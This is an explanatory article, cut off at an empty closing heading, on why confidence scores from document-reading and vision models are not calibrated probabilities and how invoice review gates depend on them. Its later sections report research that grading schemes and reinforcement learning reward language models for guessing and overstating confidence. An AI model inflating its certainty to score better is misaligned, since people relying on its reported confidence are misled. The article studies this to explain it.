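# Why vision-model confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, and how to handle them before human review

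## What is a confidence score, and when is it a probability?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a computer vision or document-reading model returns with an answer, intended to indicate how reliable that answer is. Companies that process invoices, receipts and forms use these scores to decide which results a person should check. The model that reads the page is called the extractor. It may be an optical character recognition (OCR) system, which turns images of text into characters, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and generates text. Each item the company asks for, such as a date or an invoice number, is called a field.

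Suppose an extractor reads a scanned supplier's invoice and returns a total of 1,482.50 with a confidence score of 0.95. The value then reaches a review gate, which either accepts a field automatically or sends it to a person. This gate accepts every field that scores 0.90 or above, so the total goes into the accounting system without anyone comparing it with the page.

Vendors recommend gates much like this one. AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review*, a guide to Amazon's document-processing software, suggests a starting threshold of 0.8, and Box, which sells cloud storage, tells customers that extractions at 0.90 and above typically need minimal review. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* says that a prediction scored 0.95 "is likely correct 19 out of 20 times". This treats the score as a probability, which would let the company work out the gate's error rate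 from the scores alone. That works only if the scores match how often the predictions are correct, whatever kind of model produced them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Their formal definition of perfect calibration is

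$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Put in words, among all the answers that carry a given score, the share of correct answers equals the score.

Now suppose the company checks 1,000 fields with a score of 0.95 and finds that 870 are correct. If the score were calibrated, about 50 would be wrong, but the gate has passed 130 errors. The gate worked as configured, and its logs would not reveal the problem because the wrong fields have the same score as the correct ones. The company can find the errors only by comparing fields with the documents.

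An extractor is overconfident if its scores are higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if they are lower. Both faults cost money, and underconfidence does so because people check fields that were already correct.

A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing what to review. Suppose an extractor assigns 0.90 to every field and is right 90% of the time. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it contains no information about any particular field, so no threshold can separate the wrong fields from the right ones. A threshold of 0.90 accepts every field, errors included, and a threshold of 0.91 sends every field to a person. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes how to produce such a score by replacing a model's top probability on every case with its average accuracy. This reduces the measured calibration error to zero but removes all case-specific information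 from the score.

The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. A score can also discriminate well and still be very poorly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the extreme case of a model that returns a number just under 0.5 for every negative example and just over 0.5 for every positive one. These scores separate the two classes perfectly but are nearly useless as probabilities.

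The second fault matters less for a review gate, because a gate uses only the order of the scores. A company with labelled examples can find a cut-off that works even if the scores are meaningless as percentages. The fault becomes a problem when someone picks 0.95 expecting 5% errors, or reuses one extractor's threshold on another whose scores run on a different scale.

### Measuring both on one batch of fields

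Four measures recur in research on this subject. To show how each works, we use an invented batch containing the 1,000 fields from before and another 1,000 with lower scores.

| Score | Fields | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 870 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 600 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Every score in the batch is too high, but the order is right: fields with higher scores are correct more often.

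**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between score and accuracy. To compute it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the share of answers the bin holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ the total number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share correct in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ the bin's average score. For the batch, that gives 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.065, so the gap between a bin's average score and its share correct averages 6.5 percentage points, weighted by bin size. But the gate at 0.90 accepts only the top row, where the gap is 8 points.

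We group scores into bins because few answers share exactly the same score, so a finite sample has too few answers at each score to estimate the fraction that are correct. The choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary, and it affects the result. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that twenty bins give a different ECE from ten. Wide bins can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence in one half of a bin cancels out underconfidence in the other.

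**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct field has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 image classifiers, uses it in this sense. A perfect ranking gets 1.0, and the constant score gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The invented batch gets about 0.65. That is within the range reported in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where two VLMs stated a confidence for each field they read from financial documents and got AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74 across three datasets.

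**Coverage** is the share of fields the gate accepts without review, and **selective risk** is the error rate among those accepted fields. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) formally defines both terms for classifiers that may decline to answer. With the gate at 0.90, the batch has a coverage of 50% (1,000 of 2,000 fields) and a selective risk of 13% (130 of 1,000). Lowering the gate to 0.80 raises coverage to 80% (1,600 of 2,000) and selective risk to 15.6% (250 of 1,600). Neither number is very informative alone, because a gate can achieve a very low selective risk by accepting almost no fields.

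Suppose the company calibrates the scores in this batch by replacing 0.95 with 0.87, 0.85 with 0.80 and 0.65 with 0.60. ECE drops to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.65 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which has not changed. The lowest selective risk at any threshold that accepts at least one field is still 13%. All the calibrated scores are below 0.90, so a gate at 0.90 now sends every field to review. If the company needs an error rate of 5%, it needs a score with better discrimination, which it cannot get by relabelling the existing scores.

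In published results, the score that ranks fields best is not always the best calibrated. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared several confidence scores on 267 invoice fields. A classifier trained on 40 signals, including OCR quality and agreement between two readings of the page, was best at ranking correct fields above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its ECE was 0.199. Asking the extractor five times and counting how often the answers agreed gave a much better ECE (0.075) but a much worse AUROC (0.744). A buyer who looked only at ECE would have chosen the score that is worse at finding errors. The test set is small, but *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the correlation between the two measures is generally low and sometimes close to zero.

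ECE can be especially misleading when one outcome is rare. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes values from an existing extractor, uses a small VLM to find the place on the page that supports each value, and estimates how likely that place is to be right. On one set of shareholder notices, the VLM found the right place for only 1.9% of fields before it was trained for the task. With this untrained VLM, the confidence estimate had the best AUROC (0.980) and ECE (0.006) in the paper's main results. It achieved them by giving nearly every field a low score, and the gate accepted only 1% of fields. Because of this problem, which the team calls a base-rate trap, the paper reports coverage alongside accuracy. Switching to another calibration measure may not help, because *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that always predicting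 the base rate also does at least as well as honest, informative prediction on the other calibration measures in use before that paper.

Coverage and selective risk also constrain each other, because review can remove at most one error per field reviewed. This constraint can be used to check published claims. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage and 73.3% accuracy over all fields, but these figures cannot both describe the same 267 fields. About 196 of the fields were correct, and 80% coverage means accepting about 214, so even a perfect ranking would reach only about 92% accuracy. Kumar's abstract instead gives the 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band contains less than 80% of the fields.

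### The event and the population

All of these measures assume that somebody has already decided which answers count as correct. If the invoice shows "1,482.50" and the extractor returns "1482.5", comparing characters marks the field wrong, while comparing amounts marks it right. Harikrishnan P M and colleagues convert both strings to lower case and strip the spaces before comparing them, so the missing comma would still be an error. Jin and colleagues use a separate rule for each type of field, with a tolerance for numbers and a standard format for dates. The extractor and its scores are the same under either approach, but the share of fields scored 0.95 that count as correct may differ, so the same score can be calibrated under one matching rule and overconfident under another.

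*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, uses a stricter definition, under which a financial fact is correct only if its unit, period, sign and entity are right as well as its printed characters. By this definition, a perfectly transcribed 1,482.50 is an error if it belongs to a credit note and the system records it as a charge.

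A probability must refer to an event, which here is "this field is correct under this matching rule". An extractor's score often refers to a different event. Microsoft's guide explains that a custom model's field score reflects confidence in the value's position on the page, and that a separate word score covers the transcription. It advises customers to combine the two. A note on the same page adds that the field score of custom models has included the word scores since the 2024-11-30 version of the interface. A customer who upgraded across that version may therefore have kept a threshold of 0.90 even though the meaning of the score had changed.

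These events can happen at very different rates, so one number per field cannot be the probability of both. In the *VERDICT* tests on invoices and general business forms, the extractor's value was correct for 60% of fields, and the supporting location was correct for 42% before training and 85% after it.

The probability of being right also depends on the size of the unit being scored. If an invoice has ten fields and each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole invoice has only about a 60% chance of being right, assuming the errors are independent. They probably are not, since a bad scan tends to damage several fields at once, so the company would have to measure directly how often whole invoices are right. Similarly, Lonkar points out that good calibration on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates, does not guarantee good calibration on documents.

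A confidence score can also be a probability only with respect to a specified population. Guo and colleagues define the probability over a joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, which for an invoice pipeline means a particular stream of documents. The *VERDICT* extractor, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 60% of fields in the invoices and business forms, 77% in the shareholder notices and 86% in a set of registration forms. A constant score of 0.60 would have been perfectly calibrated on the invoices and business forms but 26 points too low on the registration forms.

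The same problem arises when a single stream mixes documents from different sources. The 1,000 fields at 0.95 might consist of 500 from digital PDFs, with 475 correct, and 500 from phone photographs, with 395 correct. Overall accuracy is then 87%, but the score is exactly calibrated for the PDFs (95% correct) and 16 points too high for the photographs (79% correct).

The description also has to include how accuracy is averaged. If ninety short invoices have ten fields each, with 95% of fields correct, and ten long invoices have 200 fields each, with 80% correct, the average accuracy per invoice is 93.5%. Over all fields it is 84.7%, because the long invoices supply most of the fields. Lonkar treats this choice as part of the quantity's definition, and a company that pays for errors by the field will want the accuracy over all fields.

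For the invoice total at the start, one usable claim would be that, among totals from this company's current suppliers that score 0.95, 95% match the amount payable on the page once currency symbols and thousands separators are removed. Anyone with a sample of labelled invoices can check this claim, but it describes the group, not any single invoice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains that calibration pools every case with the same score, so a clean PDF and a creased photograph can both score 0.95 in a perfectly calibrated system even when their chances of error are very different.

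## What does the number measure in each kind of model?

The 0.95 on the invoice total could come from any of eight calculations. Each can produce a number between 0 and 1, but the numbers refer to different events. One pipeline often uses several of these calculations. For example, a classifier decides that a page is an invoice, an OCR system reads the words, and a VLM picks out the total.

### Image classifiers

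A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. Its last layer produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and the confidence score is usually the largest $p_i$. Suppose a mail-sorting classifier gives a page logits of 4 for invoice, 1 for receipt and 0 for letter. Softmax converts these to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier labels the page an invoice with a confidence of 0.94.

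The softmax score for "invoice" estimates the probability that this label is right, given that one of the three labels is right. If someone scans a passport by mistake, the three scores still add up to 1. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so logits of 1, −2 and −3 give the same top score, 0.936, as logits of 4, 1 and 0. A passport could therefore have much lower logits than a clean invoice on every label and still get an identical score. Doubling the logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 doubles the differences, which raises the top score to 0.997 without changing the predicted label.

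These scores can be extreme. In the sample output in Oracle's guide *Pretrained Document AI Models*, a receipt has a score of 1 for "receipt" and about 0.0000000065 for the runner-up, "tax form". If read as a probability, a score of 1 would mean that the classifier never mislabels such pages, which no finite test could establish.

Microsoft describes the document-type score for its custom models as an indication of how closely a document resembles the training documents. A low score may therefore mean only that a familiar supplier has redesigned its invoice.

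### Object detectors

An object detector finds things in an image, such as signatures, stamps or tick boxes in a document, and returns a box, a label and a score for each. Some detectors apply softmax to the labels plus an extra "background" label. Others score each label separately with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the scores for one box need not add up to 1. The original YOLO, the first in a widely used family of detectors, calculated its score by multiplying a class probability by an estimate of whether the box held an object and how well it fitted.

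A detector's confidence score refers to the event "an object of this kind is here", which requires a rule for how close the predicted box must be to the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 40 high around a signature, and the true box is the same size but 25 pixels further right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the ratio is 0.6. The detection is correct if the rule requires 0.5 and wrong if it requires 0.75, but its confidence score is the same in both cases.

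A detector's scores cover only the objects it found. Textract, Amazon's document-reading service, returns each detected signature as an item with a location and a score, according to AWS's *Block*. If Textract misses a signature, it returns no item for it, so there is no low score to trigger a review. A company that requires signed documents needs a separate rule for pages where Textract finds no signature.

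Microsoft's confidence score for a tick box covers both whether the mark is present and whether it is selected, so a score of 0.70 does not show which of the two is in doubt.

### OCR word confidence

An OCR system typically computes probabilities for the possible characters at each position in a word, then combines them into a word score using a formula that vendors often do not publish. The score is meant to reflect how likely the recognized characters are to match those on the page. AWS defines Textract's score more broadly, as confidence in the "accuracy of the recognized text and the accuracy of the geometry points" around it, so it also covers the text's location.

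Textract scores confidence from 0 to 100. If the raw score goes to a gate set at 0.90, the gate will accept everything that scores above 0.9 out of 100, which is probably every word on the page.

An OCR score cannot show whether the extractor chose the right text. Suppose the invoice lists a subtotal of 1,235.42 above the total of 1,482.50. If the extractor returns the subtotal as the total, the field is wrong, even if every character is correct and the OCR score is 0.99.

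Oracle's sample output for receipts shows how a company might end up relying on such a score. The merchant name, "Example cafe", has a location and pointers to two words but no score of its own. Only the individual words have scores, such as 0.999 for "Example", and these measure how well the system read each word, not whether it names the merchant.

### Similarity scores in face matching

Face-matching software converts each face image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how close two embeddings are. One common measure is cosine similarity:

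$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two embeddings. The result describes the geometry of two lists of numbers. It does not refer to an event at all until someone sets a threshold and counts how often pairs above it show the same person.

UK police forces use such thresholds for live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that London's Metropolitan Police used a minimum of 0.6 and moved to 0.64 in July 2024. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the system, recommends 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted that figure. Neither threshold means that matches above it are at least 60% or 64% likely to be right, though a UK Parliament briefing could easily suggest this by calling 0.6 an "accuracy threshold".

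The thresholds also depend on the software. South Wales Police says its threshold of 0.64 applies to the algorithm it currently uses. Essex Police, whose software comes from Corsight AI, has used a threshold of 55 since August 2024. Dividing 55 by 100 would not make it comparable with 0.64, because different algorithms can give the same pair of faces different scores.

The chance that an alert is correct depends on what share of the people walking past are on the watchlist, even if the algorithm and threshold stay the same. Suppose the software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist and correctly matches 80% of those who are. A crowd of 50,000 then produces about five false alerts. If the crowd includes 20 people on the watchlist, there are also about 16 true alerts, so about 76% of all alerts are correct. If it includes only one, the expected share falls to about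 14%.

### Token log-probability

A VLM writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts these into probabilities for the next token. A generated token's log-probability, usually called a logprob in programming documentation, is the natural logarithm of that token's probability. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.62 have log-probabilities of −0.010 and −0.478.

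The number is the probability the model assigns to a token coming next, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explains that an interface to Google's models can also return the most likely alternatives. If an invoice total came back with a probability of 0.62 for "482" and 0.35 for "432", a reviewer would know to check the middle digit.

A review gate needs one number per field, so someone has to combine the token probabilities. Suppose the VLM generates 1,482.50 as four tokens, "1", ",", "482" and ".50", with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.62 and 0.99. Five common formulas give these results:

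| Formula | Field score | Decision at a gate of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.99 | Accept |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.895 | Accept |
| Geometric mean | 0.878 | Accept |
| Minimum | 0.62 | Review |
| Product | 0.596 | Review |

The model, the page and the amount are the same in every row, so the decision depends on the formula alone.

The first-token score is the probability that the answer begins with "1". Of the five formulas, only the product gives the probability of the complete value, which is the probability that the model generates exactly this string:

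$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the image and prompt and $t_i$ is the $i$-th token. The product falls as fields get longer. With a probability of 0.97 for every token, a four-token amount scores 0.89 and a twenty-token address scores 0.54, so a gate at 0.85 accepts the amount and sends the address to a person.

The geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product, removes this penalty. But both the geometric and arithmetic means can hide one doubtful token in a long field. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.62, the arithmetic mean is 0.97. The minimum is 0.62. The minimum is useful for amounts and account numbers because one wrong digit makes the whole value wrong.

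Using the first token makes sense when the answer comes from a short list of categories, because that token often determines which category the model will write. When the answer is an amount, the first token may determine only the leading digit.

The score also depends on which tokens go into the formula. Extractors often return JSON, a text format in which field names, quotation marks and brackets surround each value. The model can usually predict those surrounding tokens almost perfectly. If the calculation for the invoice total included six of these tokens, each with a probability of 1.00, the arithmetic mean would rise from 0.895 to 0.958. The library *llm-structured-confidence* (2026) avoids this by using only the tokens that belong to each value.

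Even a correctly calculated product can be far from the chance that the amount is right. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.50 to "1,482.50" and 0.45 to "1482.50". The returned string scores only 0.50, although both strings represent the same amount and their combined probability is 0.95. The score can also be too high. A model that consistently confuses subtotals with totals may return the subtotal, 1,235.42, with a probability of 0.99.

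### Which interfaces return log-probabilities?

A pipeline can use these formulas only if the model's programming interface (API) returns log-probabilities. Several major APIs do not return them, or return them only for some models.

Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for models, in July 2025, but its newer models no longer return them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply said this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". An error message posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* supports this. Vertex AI rejected a user's request on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although the same request had worked until that day.

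OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes one setting that returns the log-probability of each output token and another that includes up to 20 alternative tokens at each position. It warns that support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. Users who ran tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

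Another user's report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, matters more for field extraction because many pipelines obtain their fields by enforcing a JSON schema. The user reports getting log-probabilities from these models for free text, but an empty list when the request enforced a schema. These are individual reports about models older than GPT-6, so a company using a newer model should send a test request with its real schema before designing a gate that relies on log-probabilities.

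Anthropic offers a compatibility layer, intended mainly for testing, that lets code written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability settings as "Ignored" and says that the layer silently ignores most unsupported settings. A request for log-probabilities therefore succeeds but returns none. The list does not apply to Claude's own API.

Companies that run an open-weight model on their own hardware have more control, because their software can read the logits directly.

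Even a finished document product can stop returning a confidence score. Extend, a document-processing company, used to provide one based on token probabilities, but Extend's *Confidence Scores* says the company is phasing it out and that current versions of its extractors return an empty value instead. Extend warns that a routing condition built on this score "will silently never fire". For example, after an upgrade, a rule that sends fields to review when the score is below 0.90 could stop sending any.

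### Verbalized confidence

A company can also ask the model for a score. If the output schema has a confidence field beside each value, the VLM writes a number there the same way it writes the amount, by generating a likely continuation of the image, the prompt and the text it has already written. Nothing in this process compares the number with the model's past accuracy.

The digits in a written confidence score have token probabilities of their own. If the model gives a probability of 0.70 to writing "0.95" and 0.20 to writing "0.90", a second run on the same page may return the same total but a different confidence score.

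The order of fields in the schema also matters. A VLM generates text from beginning to end, so if the confidence field comes first, the model writes the score before the value it is supposed to describe.

The event that a verbalized confidence score describes depends on the wording of the request. "How legible is this amount?" and "How likely is this to be the amount payable?" are different questions, and a schema that asks only for "confidence" does not specify either. The main advantage of verbalized confidence is that it works with any model that can return text, including those that do not expose log-probabilities. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, scores of this kind ranked fields only modestly well.

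### Agreement across repeated samples

Another approach is to run the extractor several times on the same page and use the fraction of runs that return the same value as the score. If seven of eight runs return 1,482.50, the score is 0.875. This score estimates the probability that another run of the same model would give the same answer.

Box (2026) describes a commercial version for its own extraction feature. The software sends several requests to a language model, groups the responses by the value returned for each field, and estimates confidence from how often each value appears. Repeated requests are useful only if the responses can differ, so Box lists ways to vary them: raising the temperature (which makes the model's choice of tokens more random), rewording the prompt, shuffling the requested fields, or asking for only some of the fields at a time.

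Agreement across repeated runs gives a rough estimate of the product of token probabilities and doesn't require access to log-probabilities. If the model generates a string with a probability of 0.60, about 60% of independent runs at the standard temperature of 1 will return it. With eight runs, the standard error of this estimate is about 17 percentage points. If the model returns a value with a probability of only 0.80, five runs will still all return it about a third of the time, because $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

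The number of runs also limits the possible scores. With five runs, the two highest are 1.0 and 0.8, so gates at 0.85 and 0.90 both accept only unanimous answers.

This score also depends on the matching rule, and will be too low if the software treats "1482.5" and "1,482.50" as different answers. An error that the model makes every time raises the score, so if all eight runs wrongly return the subtotal, the score is 1.0.

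Box states that its scores are "calibrated to approximate real-world correctness probabilities", but also advises customers to validate their thresholds on their own documents. This is sensible because agreement measures the model's consistency, and labelled examples are needed to relate that to correctness. According to Box's developer guide, Box does not save the scores, so customers who want to check them later need to store them themselves.

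### Vendors' composite scores

Many commercial extractors return a single confidence score for each field. The vendor may have combined OCR scores, model probabilities and layout information to produce it, often without publishing the formula, so buyers have to rely on the vendor's definition of the score.

Microsoft makes one of the strongest claims, defining field confidence in Azure Document Intelligence as "an estimated probability between 0 and 1 that the prediction is correct". But Microsoft also explains that the score for an optional table cell depends partly on how often that cell was empty in the training documents, so customers should expect high confidence for an empty result if most training examples were empty too. If a new supplier fills in a column that earlier suppliers left blank and the model misses an entry, the empty cell may still get a high score.

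Google makes a weaker claim for the custom extractor in its Document AI service. It defines the score as "how strongly your model associates each entity with the predicted value", where an entity is what this report calls a field. The definition is about linking a value to a field, but Google's example is about telling "Hello, world!" from "HeIIo vvorld!", which has capital I's in place of l's and two v's in place of the w. A customer cannot tell from the definition and example how much a misread character or a value assigned to the wrong field affects the score.

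LandingAI sells a document-reading service that assigns confidence scores to regions of the page, such as paragraphs and table cells. In *Introducing Confidence Scores*, Ragsdale writes that the company's score "is not a probability of correctness", and that 0.80 means only that the model was less certain than at 0.95. She still recommends a starting threshold of 0.95, which is consistent with this view because a threshold depends only on the order of the scores. If a later step in the pipeline takes a correctly read amount from the wrong cell, the score does not reflect that error.

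Extend used to return two separate scores, one from the language model's token probabilities and one from the OCR system. In its sample output, the invoice number has a model score of 1.0 and an OCR score of 0.99. Separate scores let a company see whether a problem comes from generating the value or from reading the page. Extend's current extractors return only the OCR score, and only if customers turn on citations, which link values to their source on the page.

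Some products also combine the scores of all fields into one number for the document. Extend offers both an average and a minimum, and one of its example rules processes a document automatically if the average is at least 0.98. Suppose an invoice has 40 fields, and 39 of them score 1.0 but the "total amount" field scores 0.30. The average is 0.9825, so the invoice passes. A rule based on the minimum would send it to a person.

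### The event behind each score

| Kind of score | Event it refers to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier softmax | This label is right, given that one label on the list is right | Anything that is not on the list |
| Object detector score | An object of this kind is at this location | Objects the detector missed |
| OCR word confidence | The characters match those on the page | Whether the text belongs to the requested field |
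| Face-matching similarity | None until someone tests a threshold; the score measures closeness between two embeddings | How many people on the watchlist are likely to be present |
| Token log-probability | The model generates this token next | Whether the value is true, and other ways of writing it |
| Verbalized confidence | Whatever the prompt asks about, often left undefined | The model's actual record of correct answers |
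| Agreement across samples | Another run would return the same value | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Vendor's composite score | Whatever the vendor's definition states | The formula, and often which part of the process is in doubt |

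## Why do scores differ from the share of answers that are correct?

In the invoice example, the company's extractor scored 1,000 fields at 0.95 and got 870 of them right. Such a gap can come from how the model was trained, what the score refers to, or a change in the documents. These causes need different remedies, but they can't be told apart from the score alone.

### Training on a finite set of examples

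Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss. For each training image, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so it reaches zero only when $p$ is 1.

This loss, averaged over every image the classifier could be given, is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. But training uses a finite set of images, and a large network can learn to label almost all of them correctly. Guo and colleagues point out that the network can then reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence scores.

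The mail-sorting classifier from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose every page gets the same logits, either 4, 1 and 0 or double those, the predicted label is right on all the training pages, and on 5% of new pages the runner-up is the right label instead:

| Logits | Top score | Average loss, training pages | Average loss, new pages | Accuracy, new pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 0.066 | 0.216 | 95% |
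| 8, 2, 0 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.303 | 95% |

Training favours the second row because it uses only the training pages. The classifier is no more accurate than before, but its score has gone from slightly too low to almost five points too high.

Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its loss on test images got worse while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%, so its classifications became more accurate as its probabilities got worse. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Large weights tend to produce large logits, so the weight-decay result fits the explanation, although the team says it cannot claim causality. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) later tracked a 50-layer network through training and concluded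 that cross-entropy itself increases the weights and, with them, the network's confidence.

These results led many researchers to expect that more accurate networks would be worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested that expectation on 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The best models of the time were both accurate and well calibrated, especially two designs, including the Vision Transformer, that do not use convolutions (the small sliding filters in earlier image networks). Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images, but the differences between families were greater, and the team suspects that architecture explains much of them. In one family, whether the more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depended on how many bins the team used.

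More recent work on language models shows that cross-entropy can also produce good calibration. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining removes miscalibration that is easy to correct. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its preferred answers would reduce the loss, so training should already have done this if the model can easily learn the change.

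They tested this on four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence score. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters.

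Repetition may explain why Guo's networks behaved differently from language models. The 110-layer classifier was trained on the same images hundreds of times. A language model is usually trained on most of its pretraining text only a few times, so memorizing examples is a less effective way to reduce its loss.

### Post-training of language models

The language models that companies buy have usually gone through post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plots the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after this stage. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right. After post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the match was visibly worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai,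 Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints both plots.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can push a model's scores above the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a digit on an invoice is blurred, and on pages that look like this one the total is 1,482.50 in 70% of cases and 1,432.50 in the other 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model generates the two amounts with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, which makes it right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always generates 1,482.50, it is right 70% of the time and earns more reward. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of that amount towards 1, although the amount is still correct in only 70% of cases.

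Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the model Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers, which had both learned with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model to favour the answer people preferred from a pair. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared four methods and also found that the DPO version had the worst calibration.

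The evidence on whether post-training harms calibration is mixed. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and found that post-training improved both ECE and AUROC for all three kinds of confidence score it tested and across model sizes. Studies may disagree partly because they use different types of score. A base model has little training in following instructions, so it may respond badly when a prompt asks how sure it is. Post-training may have damaged a particular extractor's scores, but a buyer cannot assume that it has.

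Reasoning before answering can instead make confidence too low. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models write out their working on grade-school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples for each problem gave other answers, so confidence was well below accuracy. They suggest that a model can be calibrated this way only if it can predict its likely answers before it starts writing, which is hard when the answer takes several steps. They did not test documents, but copying a printed total may be more like answering a trivia question, and adding up line items more like solving a mathematics problem.

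Another reason for overconfidence, according to Kalai and colleagues, is the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. For example, if an extractor has a 30% chance of guessing a blurred total correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while leaving the field blank earns nothing.

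"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing wrong answers and telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the required confidence is $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would score −6 on average. Guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above 90%.

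This argument applies most directly to whether a model answers at all, and it explains inflated confidence scores less well. Right-or-wrong grading ignores the confidence score, so it gives developers no incentive to make that score accurate, but it does not directly reward a high one. The paper offers a proof and the survey of benchmarks, but does not test whether training under different grading changes a model's confidence.

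### Stated confidence and the model's own reasoning

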